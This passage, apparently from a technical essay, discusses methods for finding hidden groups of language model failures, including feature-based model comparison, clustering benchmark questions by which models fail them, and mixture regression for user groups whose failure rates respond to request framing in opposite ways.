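The method found differences that didn't show up in the average. Llama 2 7B's chat version predicted the texts worse than the base model overall, but it did better on 17 of the 26 features that distinguished them, many of which involved narrative style and common phrases. Tjuatja and Neubig also used the features to predict which of two models would generate certain strings more often. Six of eight predictions were significant at the 5% level, though only three would remain so after a standard correction for eight tests.

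A developer could use a similar comparison to see which kinds of prompts a safety update had affected. Tjuatja and Neubig note that the results depend on the autoencoder's settings and that the automatic labels are sometimes wrong. Like Domino, the method can find only slices that are visible in the text.

*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) relies much less on the text. It groups tasks mainly by which models fail on them, so two tasks with five failing models each can belong to different clusters if the models differ. Saban ran 18 models on 2,664 questions from six benchmarks and kept the 1,253 on which at least one of four leading models failed. These formed 25 clusters, most of which contained questions from several benchmarks.

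To test whether the groups were useful, Saban built them without one model's results and used a small sample of questions to rank that model's weaknesses. With 50 questions spread across the groups, the agreement between the estimated and true rankings (Kendall's τ, where 1 is perfect) was 0.81. It was 0.34 with random questions and 0.64 with questions spread evenly across benchmarks. The advantage disappeared with larger samples, and with 100 questions, spreading them across benchmarks did slightly better.

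Some of the failures look like scoring errors. According to Saban's counts, all four leading models failed 356 of 500 questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and 453 of 500 short programming problems from MBPP. Much older models answer most MMLU questions correctly. A cluster of tasks that every model fails may therefore show a fault in the test rather than a weakness in the models, which is still useful to know.

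The idea could help with hidden groups because each model's reply is another outcome for the same prompt. Suppose 18 models all had the weakness in the fiction example and failed independently within each group. A developer could then use one framed reply from each model to find about 365 of group B's 500 prompts, with about 50 false alarms. The other 17 models' replies would not help if only one model had the weakness.

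### Groups that differ only in how they respond

Latent-subgroup regression has a clear advantage when groups of users send the same kinds of requests and have the same overall failure rate, but a feature of the requests affects that rate differently in each group. Suppose that for half of a model's users, 2% of plain requests and 20% of framed requests fail, and for the other half the rates are reversed. Each user sends 20 requests of each kind, and nothing else distinguishes the two halves.

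Plain and framed requests both fail 11% of the time, so a property search would find nothing. An interaction model would also find nothing, because there is no recorded group for framing to interact with. Clustering the requests' embeddings wouldn't work because requests from the different groups look the same. Ranking users by number of failures wouldn't work either, because the expected number is 4.4 for every user. A mixture of regressions uses the pattern of failures within each user's record. If its coefficients were correct, it would put about 98% of users in the right group.

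With only one feature, a developer could do this by hand by comparing each user's failure rates on framed and plain requests. With ten features, 40 requests per user would be too few to estimate each user's coefficients separately. A mixture estimates only one set of coefficients per group, so it can combine evidence from many users.

Some close relatives of the mixture have the same advantage. In *Tree-Structured Clustering in Fixed Effects Models* (2015), Berger and Tutz present their tree-based method as an alternative with the same objectives but no assumption about how the effects are distributed. Panel clusterwise regression also looks for groups of this kind.

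All of these methods need several outcomes from each user, because with only one the opposite effects would cancel.
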